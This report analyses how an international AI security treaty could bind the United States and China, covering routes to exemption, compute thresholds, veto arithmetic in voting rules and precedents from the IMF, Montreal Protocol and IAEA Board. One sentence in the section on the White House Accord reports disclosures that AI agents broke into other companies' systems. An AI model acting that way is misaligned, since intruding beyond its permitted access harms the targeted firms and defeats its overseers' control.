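# Treaty designs for binding the leading AI powers to their own rules

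## What it means to bind the strongest parties, and where AI agreements stand

An AI security treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, with some way for each state to check on the others. Proposals have multiplied because many researchers and several heads of AI companies fear that such systems could escape human control or help people make weapons. As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists.

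Any such treaty depends on the leading AI powers, the states whose developers and chips set the frontier. In late 2026 those are the United States and China. Hopes for a global approach rest on cooperation between the two, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and each has grown more sceptical of the other's AI strategy. Other countries also have reason for caution, because states that lead in a dangerous technology often exempt themselves from the security rules they write for others. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids everyone else to become one. An exemption here means any legal or practical route by which a powerful state escapes a rule that binds others. The drafters of an AI treaty must close those routes to the United States, China and any state that later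 overtakes them, while still giving all of them a reason to join.

### How a treaty binds a state

A state usually accepts a treaty in two steps. Its representative first signs the text, which signals an intention to join. The state later ratifies the treaty, formally agreeing to be bound by it. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before ratifying. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. A state that has ratified a treaty in force is a party to it, and every other state is a non-party.

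The gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it can last for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and neither has ratified it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work, a state that has signed but not ratified need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It can end even that duty by announcing that it will not join.

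Under Article 34 of the same convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an outsider takes on a duty only if the parties intend it and the outsider accepts in writing. The one exception is that a treaty rule can slowly become customary law, which binds states generally, though a state that objects persistently while the custom forms is usually exempt. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and never ratified it, yet American officials treat much of it as custom. A group of states therefore cannot bind an absent power by treaty alone, but it can change its own conduct towards that power, for instance by refusing to sell it equipment.

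Many of the AI agreements reported in newspapers are political declarations or deals between a government and companies, not treaties. Governments can abandon a political declaration without breaking international law, and a government's deal with companies creates no duty towards any other state.

### Five routes to exemption

A powerful state can escape a rule in five ways.

- It can hold a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision alone. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with a World Court judgment in Nicaragua's favour.
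- It can close sites to inspectors. The United States accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement that leaves out facilities of direct national security significance.
- It can control the enforcement technology. Until May 2000 the American government degraded the satellite positioning signal open to civilians while its own forces used an accurate one, and a state whose companies make the chips that police an AI limit might do something similar.
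- It can depart. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and six months later the treaty's limits no longer applied to it.
- It can never join. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed outside the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines.

The examples are mostly American because the United States led in most of the technologies involved. If China led in AI, it would have the same options.

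Two tests follow from the list. The first, objection from inside, is whether the rule still operates when the strongest party has joined but votes against a finding, turns an inspector away or disputes a penalty. The second, refusal to join, is what the remaining parties can still do if the strongest state never ratifies.

A design that passes one test may fail the other for the same reason. If a treaty gives its strongest member no veto, the rules survive that member's objection, but the state also has a good reason not to join. The nuclear test ban shows how much refusal can damage a treaty. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States and China, have ratified it. Thirty years on, it is still not in force, although well over 150 states have ratified it. A preparatory commission runs a working network of monitoring stations, but no state can yet demand the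 on-site inspections that the treaty promises.

### Developers, chips and compute thresholds

Most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate three things. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running very large amounts of data through it.

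Developers do this on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Unlike software, which anyone can copy in seconds, chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so an inspector can in principle count them and a government can stop them at a border. The United States already leads restrictions that keep the most advanced chips from China, according to ABC News.

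A compute threshold is a limit stated as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation puts that total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of words, roughly) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips finish the job in about 35 days. That run would just cross the line of 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The attraction for a treaty drafter is that a threshold applies to an American laboratory and a Chinese one in the same words. Its weakness is drift: as training methods improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, and a fixed number catches less and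 less of what it was meant to catch.

### AI agreements in late 2026

None of the AI commitments and proposals of autumn 2026 legally binds the leading AI powers, and none gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a developer's premises.

| Text or proposal | Date (2026) | Who has accepted it | Legal force | Inspection or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 25–26 | United States, China | Political commitment | Neither |
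| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary | Companies to work with independent auditors; no legal penalties |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 9 | Some governments and companies | Political declaration | None in binding form |
| UN Secretary-General's proposed global framework | November 23 | Nobody yet | None | None yet |
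| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | November | Nobody yet | None | None yet |

The US-China commitment matters most because it is the only one that both leading AI powers have made to each other. It came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23–25. Economic officials had prepared it in New York, where they discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (2026). The two governments then announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents, in near-identical sentences that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The US version calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for all AI, and schedules the next exchange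 "by" November. The Chinese version, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also carried, calls it an AI dialogue and schedules the exchange "in" November.

Neither sentence defines an incident or obliges anyone to report one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, observed that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though some experts in the article valued the working groups as a way to stop problems escalating. Progress since then has been modest. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carried remarks in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established but the warning channel as something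 the two countries were still setting up. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

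The White House Accord is more detailed but further from being a treaty, since no foreign state takes part in it. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies undertook to work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to keep their tools from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The second promise was a response to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their own AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump likened the document to a constitution. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" and notes that the signatories left room for later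 legislation. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

The Straits Times reported that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia attended the White House meeting that produced the Accord. The audits they promised could one day give an international inspector working methods. But no foreign government has a say in the audits, and China has no more reason to trust the results than the United States would have to trust Chinese audits.

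The United States has opposed stronger AI agreements all year. In February the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed the "rejection of global governance" among the themes of its delegation's speech in New Delhi. The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk contrasted with the safety focus of the Bletchley Declaration, endorsed by 28 signatories in Britain in 2023. On September 2 the G20's members met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and industrial growth. The members, including China and Russia, also endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which encourage states to avoid creating new regulatory agencies for AI.

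Then, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump promised to block either international rules or strong rules of any kind, depending on the report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) has him opposing "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". Under either reading, a drafter should assume the United States will probably refuse to join, at least while this administration lasts.

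China's leaders speak more warmly of common rules. Xi called at the Shenzhen meeting for coordination on AI security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, EconoTimes reported, and Beijing promotes its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would need Chinese cooperation, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" in response, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, ABC News reported. Beijing saw a rule that would slow China and preserve the American lead, in effect an exemption for the United States. Nobody has yet tested China's support for shared rules by proposing a treaty that would send inspectors into Chinese data centres.

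Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be close to impossible, and that the two presidents need only acknowledge a shared risk to create political space. That is sensible advice on how to begin. Both governments have now made such an acknowledgement, but either could withdraw it without penalty.

The Paris Call of November 9 is a political declaration, which its signatories can abandon without breaking international law. The UN Secretary-General's call of November 23 for a global framework and Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact are proposals, not yet treaties that states could ratify. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, as The Straits Times noted. A framework convention is a treaty, but states usually accept general duties first and negotiate the hard limits later.

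The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified it. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. Even if ratified, it would therefore leave the most dangerous uses of AI to each government's discretion.

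### Two detailed drafts

Two proposals go much further than anything governments have put forward. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligent AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the compute used in training and tracks AI chips.

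In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, described how several states might develop the most advanced AI in one jointly governed project. The governments would share votes over a single developer, so the struggle over exemptions would shift from how rival laboratories are inspected to how those votes are allocated.

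## Choosing a voting rule that leaves no state with a veto

After an AI treaty took effect, its parties would still have to make many decisions, such as lowering a compute threshold as training methods improve, approving a budget, appointing a chief inspector and occasionally declaring that a member has broken the rules. The voting rule determines which of these decisions they can make against the wishes of the United States or China. Some treaties give a state a veto openly, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Others do it indirectly, by giving a state a large enough share of the votes to block a decision, and drafters may miss this if they don't do the arithmetic.

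### Who can pass a measure, and who can block it

| Rule | Who can pass a measure | Who can block it | Why a leading power accepts or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All members, if only by staying silent | Any one member | Accepts, because nobody can outvote it, though its rivals can also block |
| Simple majority, equal votes | More than half the members | Half the members | Usually refuses if the decisions bind it |
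| Supermajority, equal votes | A larger share, often two thirds | A minority, often just over a third | May accept if it can count on enough allies to block |
| Weighted votes | Members who together hold the quota | Members who together hold more than the remainder | Accepts if its own weight is enough to block; smaller states resist for the same reason |
| Double majority | A majority of members that also holds a majority of some weight | Either enough members or enough weight | May accept if states with similar interests control one of the two majorities |

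Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Lockwood Payton (2010) observed that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, yet often decide by consensus anyway. These rules probably matter even when they go unused, because a diplomat who could be outvoted has more reason to settle than one who can block a decision alone. A clause that allows a vote when consensus fails is therefore very different from one that requires consensus.

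A study of about 300 organisations by Blake and Payton, summarised in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, found that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity. Unanimity has a particular drawback for AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), discussing rules built into AI chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that if every major state must approve a new restriction, the state most tolerant of risk sets the level of risk for all of them.

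That argument assumes that developers may continue until the parties agree to stop them. A treaty could instead forbid training above a threshold until the parties license it, and a veto would then slow development. Aarne and Petrie noted that some people might welcome this, since the most dangerous work would need the consent of every major state. But a veto over licences lets its holder demand concessions from everyone else. Drafters should decide what happens when a vote fails before they choose the required majority.

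Powerful states accept simple majority votes mostly when the result does not bind them. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution placed no limits on American developers.

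Raising the required majority makes decisions slower and harder to reach, because more states must agree, but it leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted and exploited. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, concluded that every major system handles this trade-off unsatisfactorily. They proposed quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes at a price that rises with the square of the number, so that ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. A state could then prevail on the few matters it cares about most, but could not afford to do so every time. They conceded that the idea may be too unusual for states to adopt soon.

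A more practical answer is to set different majorities for different decisions. A modest majority makes sense for lowering a threshold, where delay would do harm. A decision that forced a developer to hand over its model would expose one state to heavy losses, so that state would reasonably want the protection of a larger majority. States also protect themselves through the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted votes. They interpret exit as insurance for weak states. A leading AI power would want the same insurance, but its departure would do far more damage than a weak state's.

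### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose that the members of a council hold 100 votes between them and that a measure needs a quota of q votes. A member with weight w has a veto if

w > 100 − q,

because the others then hold fewer than q votes. It follows that the highest quota that leaves nobody with a veto is 100 minus the weight of the largest member.

If n members have one vote each and a measure needs k votes to pass, any n − k + 1 members can block it. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, so any seven members can block it even if no permanent member uses its veto. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few, because if six Security Council members withhold their votes, the other nine can still pass the resolution.

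Suppose a council has five members with weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, where the two largest stand for the leading AI powers. The Banzhaf index measures each member's influence by looking at every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail were that member to switch to "no", and its index is its share of all the decisive cases. At a quota of 51, for instance, the members with 25, 20 and 10 votes can pass a proposal together with 55. It would fail if any one of them switched, so all three are decisive, including the smallest.

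| Weight | Quota 51 | Quota 67 | Quota 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 of 27 (33%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| 25 | 7 of 27 (26%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| 20 | 5 of 27 (19%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| 15 | 3 of 27 (11%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| 10 | 3 of 27 (11%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Combinations that can pass a measure, out of 32 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
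| Members with a veto | None | None | The two largest |

Influence does not closely follow voting weight. At a quota of 51, the member with 15 votes has no more influence than the member with 10, and at 67 the second-largest member has as much as the largest. At 76 both leaders have a veto, since each holds more than 24 votes, but their index barely changes between 67 and 76 because so few combinations of members can pass anything at the higher quota. A drafter who calculated only the index could miss the vetoes, so the veto formula needs to be applied separately.

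The index also treats every combination as equally likely, although real states vote with their allies. At a quota of 67, the largest member can block a measure with any one of the other four, so a leading power with a single dependable client state would have a veto in practice. It would need more partners to block a measure in a bigger council with a lower maximum voting weight.

Weights can also change. If they follow the economy or computing capacity, a member that grows from 30 votes to 34 gains a veto at a quota of 67 without any amendment to the treaty. A clause capping each member's weight at 100 minus the quota would prevent this. MacAskill's joint project would exceed any such cap, because it would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to block any measure and, under a simple majority, to pass one alone.

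### How the United States kept its veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has 191 members and weights their votes mainly by their financial subscriptions. It calls these subscriptions "quotas", a term this report uses differently. IMF documents state that any change to them needs 85% of the votes and the consent of each member whose subscription would change. A member with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block any change, and only the United States has that many. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) reports the US share as 16.52%, and it is still about 16.5%. No other member is close to 15%.

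The veto caused a long delay after December 2010, when the Fund's governors agreed on a package of reforms to its board and subscriptions. By April 2015 most members had approved the package, but the United States, which needed authorisation from Congress, had not (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The package included an amendment to the Fund's charter, which had to be accepted by three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. By January 21, 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the American share, that total would have been about 77%, and the amendment would have failed even though nearly four fifths of the Fund's members were in favour.

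Reforms of the IMF's voting shares have left the American veto in place, as *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* pointed out. The original charter required an 80% majority for amendments, when the United States held well over 20% of the votes. As the American share fell towards 20%, the members raised the requirement to 85% to preserve the veto. The World Bank's members did the same in 1989, and the World Bank's *United States* page puts the American share in its main lending arm at 16.05% as of April 2026, just enough for a veto. An AI treaty that caps each member's voting weight should therefore also cap the majority required, or a leading power whose share is falling may bargain for a higher one.

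### How the Montreal Protocol binds the outvoted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a rare procedure that lets a majority of states tighten the obligations of all. It applies to "adjustments", which are changes to the amounts and dates for chemicals that the treaty already controls.

The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before they meet. According to the text reproduced by Japan's trade ministry, METI, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. Adoption then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, plus a further majority described below. No state has to ratify the change. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it, unless the decision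 sets another date. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause.

The original text required the two thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. *The London Amendment (1990)*, from the United Nations Environment Programme, replaced that condition with two separate majorities, one among the developing countries that qualify for a slower timetable and one among all other parties. The United States has one vote in the second group, so it can block an adjustment only if about half of that group joins it, or if a third of all voting parties does.

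The parties have used the procedure to make real cuts. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought forward the phase-out dates for several chemicals, including the main CFCs, whose deadline in developed countries moved from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that these changes were binding on all parties and took effect the following September. On paper, the procedure passes the test of objection from inside. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so it has not been tested against a superpower that was outvoted.

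American law is another weak point. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American courts could not enforce a later decision of the parties as law. The case concerned exemptions for a pesticide, not an adjustment, but it suggests that an international obligation could bind the United States while its companies remained free to ignore it. Each party to an AI treaty would need to pass laws in advance that give effect to future adjustments.

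The procedure suits compute thresholds. Drafters could put the number in an annex and let the parties lower it by adjustment, with less notice than the year or so that the Protocol requires. New kinds of obligation would still require amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. That limit is part of the appeal for powerful states, because they know roughly what others can later impose on them when they decide to join.

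### Double majorities and what they count

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects, mostly in developing countries, uses a simpler double majority. Its council has 32 members: 16 represent developing countries, 14 represent developed countries, and 2 represent central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Paragraph 26 of the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) requires the council to seek consensus first. If the council can't reach consensus, any member can demand a formal vote. To pass, a measure then needs the support of states that make up 60% of participants and have provided 60% of all contributions since the fund began.

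Rich donors can block a measure together, and so can developing countries. A single state could do it only with more than 40% of the contributions. The IMF also requires a double majority for amendments, but its 85% threshold gives one state a veto, so whether a state has a veto depends more on the thresholds than on the use of a double majority. Amendments to the Facility's founding instrument need consensus, so any participant can prevent a change to the voting rule. This case is also limited as evidence because the council decides how to spend money and does not restrict what its strongest members may build.

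For AI, the hard choice is what to count for the second majority. The United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. That share would give it a veto if a treaty counted capacity the way the Facility counts contributions, with a 60% threshold, or the way the Protocol originally counted consumption of a chemical, with a 50% threshold. Requiring majorities in separate groups of states, as the London Amendment does, avoids this problem only if each group is large enough. If the group of leading AI powers contained just the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. A third member would remove the individual vetoes, and five or six members would make it harder for one leader to block a decision with a single ally.

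### Will the leading AI powers accept less than a veto?

Several proposals assume that they will not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviewed agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It suggested that a broad AI agreement could offer permanent seats or extra decision-making power to the states that lead in AI. A permanent seat with one ordinary vote guarantees a leader a voice in every decision, and is a much smaller concession than extra votes. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, giving the United States and China a veto each.

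At the other extreme, in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, Guerreschi criticises processes that depend on unanimity and vetoes. He proposes an assembly that would write a binding AI treaty, with votes weighted at first by population and GDP. He gives no formula, but if population and GDP counted equally, the United States would have roughly 15% of the world's votes and China about 17%. Neither could block a two-thirds majority alone, and together they would fall just short of the share needed to do so. The assembly could begin without either of them. Guerreschi hopes to attract other states with a jointly owned AI laboratory costing more than $15 billion, and with temporary advantages for the first seven states and companies to join.

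Aarne and Petrie explain that a leading state would object to any such scheme because, without enough votes to block new rules, it would have to trust the others not to combine against it. The other states might slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or try to force a leading developer state to share its technology. Drafters cannot easily prevent this by promising that all rules will be neutral, because a rule written in general terms may still affect mostly one country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand the power to block new rules.

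They also reply that a supermajority that can overrule any single state protects everyone against a state that becomes too powerful. Governments that do not know whether they will be that state may prefer a rule with no vetoes, much as people who do not know whether they will fall ill may prefer to share the cost of insurance.

In late 2026 this reply is more persuasive to China than to the United States, which leads in chips and has little doubt about its present rank. It still matters to American planners who worry that China will lead in the 2030s, since a veto for both countries would protect China then too. Uncertainty also grows with the time horizon. Drafters could use this by giving the leaders a blocking share that expires on a fixed date, say eight years after the treaty enters into force, so that each leader is protected only for the period in which it can predict its position.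 The share must expire without a further vote, because a leader could otherwise use its veto to keep it.

### Voting without an absent leader

A voting rule cannot bind a state that never joins, but it can determine whether the remaining parties are able to act. Suppose that the largest member of the five-member council stays out and the treaty still requires 67 votes. The other four hold only 70 votes between them, so each has a veto. Requiring 67% of the votes that the actual parties hold, or 47 of 70, would still leave the second-largest member with a veto, because it has 25 votes and blocking would take only 24. If the absent state were the United States, this rule would give China a veto that it would not have if all five members joined. A quota of 60%, or 42 votes, would remove that veto. Drafters need to check the formula for every plausible membership, including those where any one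 of the leading powers stays out.

Offering a state generous voting power may not persuade it to join a treaty. The 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining reserved a seat on the International Seabed Authority's council for the state with the largest economy. It also allowed small groups of council members, including a group of four to which that state would belong, to block important decisions. The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, but the Senate has never consented to ratification.

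Other states can still set up institutions without the United States. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States was not among the named founders.

A treaty can also give outsiders a reason to join, or at least to comply, as the London Amendment did. It obliged parties to ban trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties, but allowed a meeting of the parties to exempt an outsider that had submitted data and fully complied with the limits. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to chips or cloud services, so that an outsider's access would depend on a vote it could not take part in. To keep that leverage, the treaty should also fix the formula for a newcomer's voting weight in advance. Otherwise a leading power could stay out until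 the parties offered it a veto in exchange for joining.

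## Letting a majority declare a breach: the IAEA Board of Governors

The parties to an AI treaty would sometimes have to decide whether one of them had broken it, and the accused state would want to stop the vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons, has a procedure in which no member has a veto. Its 35-member Board of Governors can vote by simple majority to find a state in noncompliance with its obligations, and Russia and China have lost several of these votes. But the Board has never made such a finding against a great power, and the nuclear rules give it little opportunity to do so.

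### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Article XII.C of the Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, sets out what happens when inspectors find a problem:

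1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff.
2. The Director General must pass the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to correct it at once.
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. This is the referral.
5. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment.

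*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board can take the later steps together or one after another. The Statute obliges the Board to make the referral but sets no deadline, so the Board can find a state in breach and then wait. It waited more than four months in Iran's first case and almost fifteen months in the second.

The process can also be delayed before the vote. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2020) describes several steps in which the Agency asks a state for clarification and reports its concerns to the Board. The Director General usually sets out the facts and leaves the legal conclusion to the Board. In November 2003 he reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The Board did not find a breach until September 2005, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a settlement.

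The standard of proof is the most useful part of the procedure for AI. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board must give a state a reasonable chance to reassure it, but can then act if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. The Board does not have to prove diversion, because definitive proof is likely to be hard to obtain, according to a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022). A state therefore can't escape a finding by locking inspectors out. The paper also warns that the agreements do not define noncompliance precisely, which gives the Board flexibility, but that the Board could damage the system's credibility by using the term inconsistently.

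### Who sits on the Board

Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of the eight regions not represented among the ten. This currently fills 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and an elected member cannot stand for the next term.

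The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India always qualify as most advanced. India built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it votes on whether other countries have complied with the treaty. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of negotiations over the Board's membership, reports that the United States described the designated members as "de facto permanent" as early as 1969.

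Nobody has defined "most advanced". Mayhew found that an expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on a list of criteria but could not agree how to weigh them. Changing the number of seats is harder still. Members adopted an amendment in 1984 that made room for China, but it took effect only in 1990. In 1999 they agreed to enlarge the Board to 43, which requires acceptance by two thirds of all members. By 2025 only 68 had accepted, and the Agency's growth had raised the number needed from 96 in 2007 to 120. Which countries lead in AI could change much faster than members have approved these amendments.

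### The votes so far

A finding needs a majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. Two thirds of the Board, or 24 members, must be present. A finding needs 18 votes in favor if all 35 members vote, but only 12 if 12 of them abstain.

| State and date | Decision | For–against–abstaining | Opposed by | Security Council response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Finding and referral | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Resolution condemning Iraq |
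| Romania, June 1992 | Past breach reported for information | No vote | Nobody | None |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Finding and referral | 28–2–4 | China, Libya | Resolution urging compliance |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Further finding and referral | 31–0–2 | Nobody | No resolution until 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | Finding, reported for information | No vote | Nobody | No penalties |
| Iran, September 2005 | Finding only | 22–1–12 | Venezuela | Not yet involved |
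| Iran, February 2006 | Referral | 27–3–5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | Finding and referral | 17–6–11 | Russia, China and four others | None |
| Iran, June 2025 | Finding only | 19–3–11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | Not yet involved |
| Iran, September 2026 | Referral | 23–3–8 | Russia, China, Niger | Meeting in October, no new penalties |

How the Board treats abstentions has mattered more than the size of the majority it requires. Every counted decision in the table won more than two thirds of the votes cast, so requiring two thirds of those voting would have changed none of them. Requiring two thirds of all 35 members would have blocked the finding against Syria, both findings against Iran, and the 2026 referral, which would have fallen one vote short. Many governments will not vote against a powerful state's friend but will agree to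 abstain, and the Board's rule lets them abstain without protecting the accused.

Under the Statute, a member that owes two years of dues loses its vote. Diplomats told the Associated Press that one member could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because of arrears (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Statute does not stop an accused member from voting in its own case.

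### Iran since June 2025

The June 2025 finding came out of a long investigation into uranium traces inspectors had found at undeclared sites. On May 31 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not credibly explained the traces. ABC News reported that Western officials suspect the programme was meant to produce weapons, while Iran says all its nuclear work is peaceful. On June 12 the Board found Iran in noncompliance, partly because the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it left the referral for later.

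Iran rejected the decision as political and announced a new uranium-enrichment plant. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. At the end of June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, complaining that the Agency had not condemned the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

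Inspectors have since visited some undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and the Agency has been unable to verify what happened to it. Two further Board resolutions did not restore access. Britain's ambassador introduced the first, a Western text, in November 2025 (Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). In the second, in June 2026, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining stocks, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

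The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, a little over six months into a second war. Iran's foreign ministry blamed any noncompliance on the American and Israeli attacks, Xinhua reported. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came before them and concerned much older work, but they are a better answer to the later complaint about access. Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Western powers cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained.

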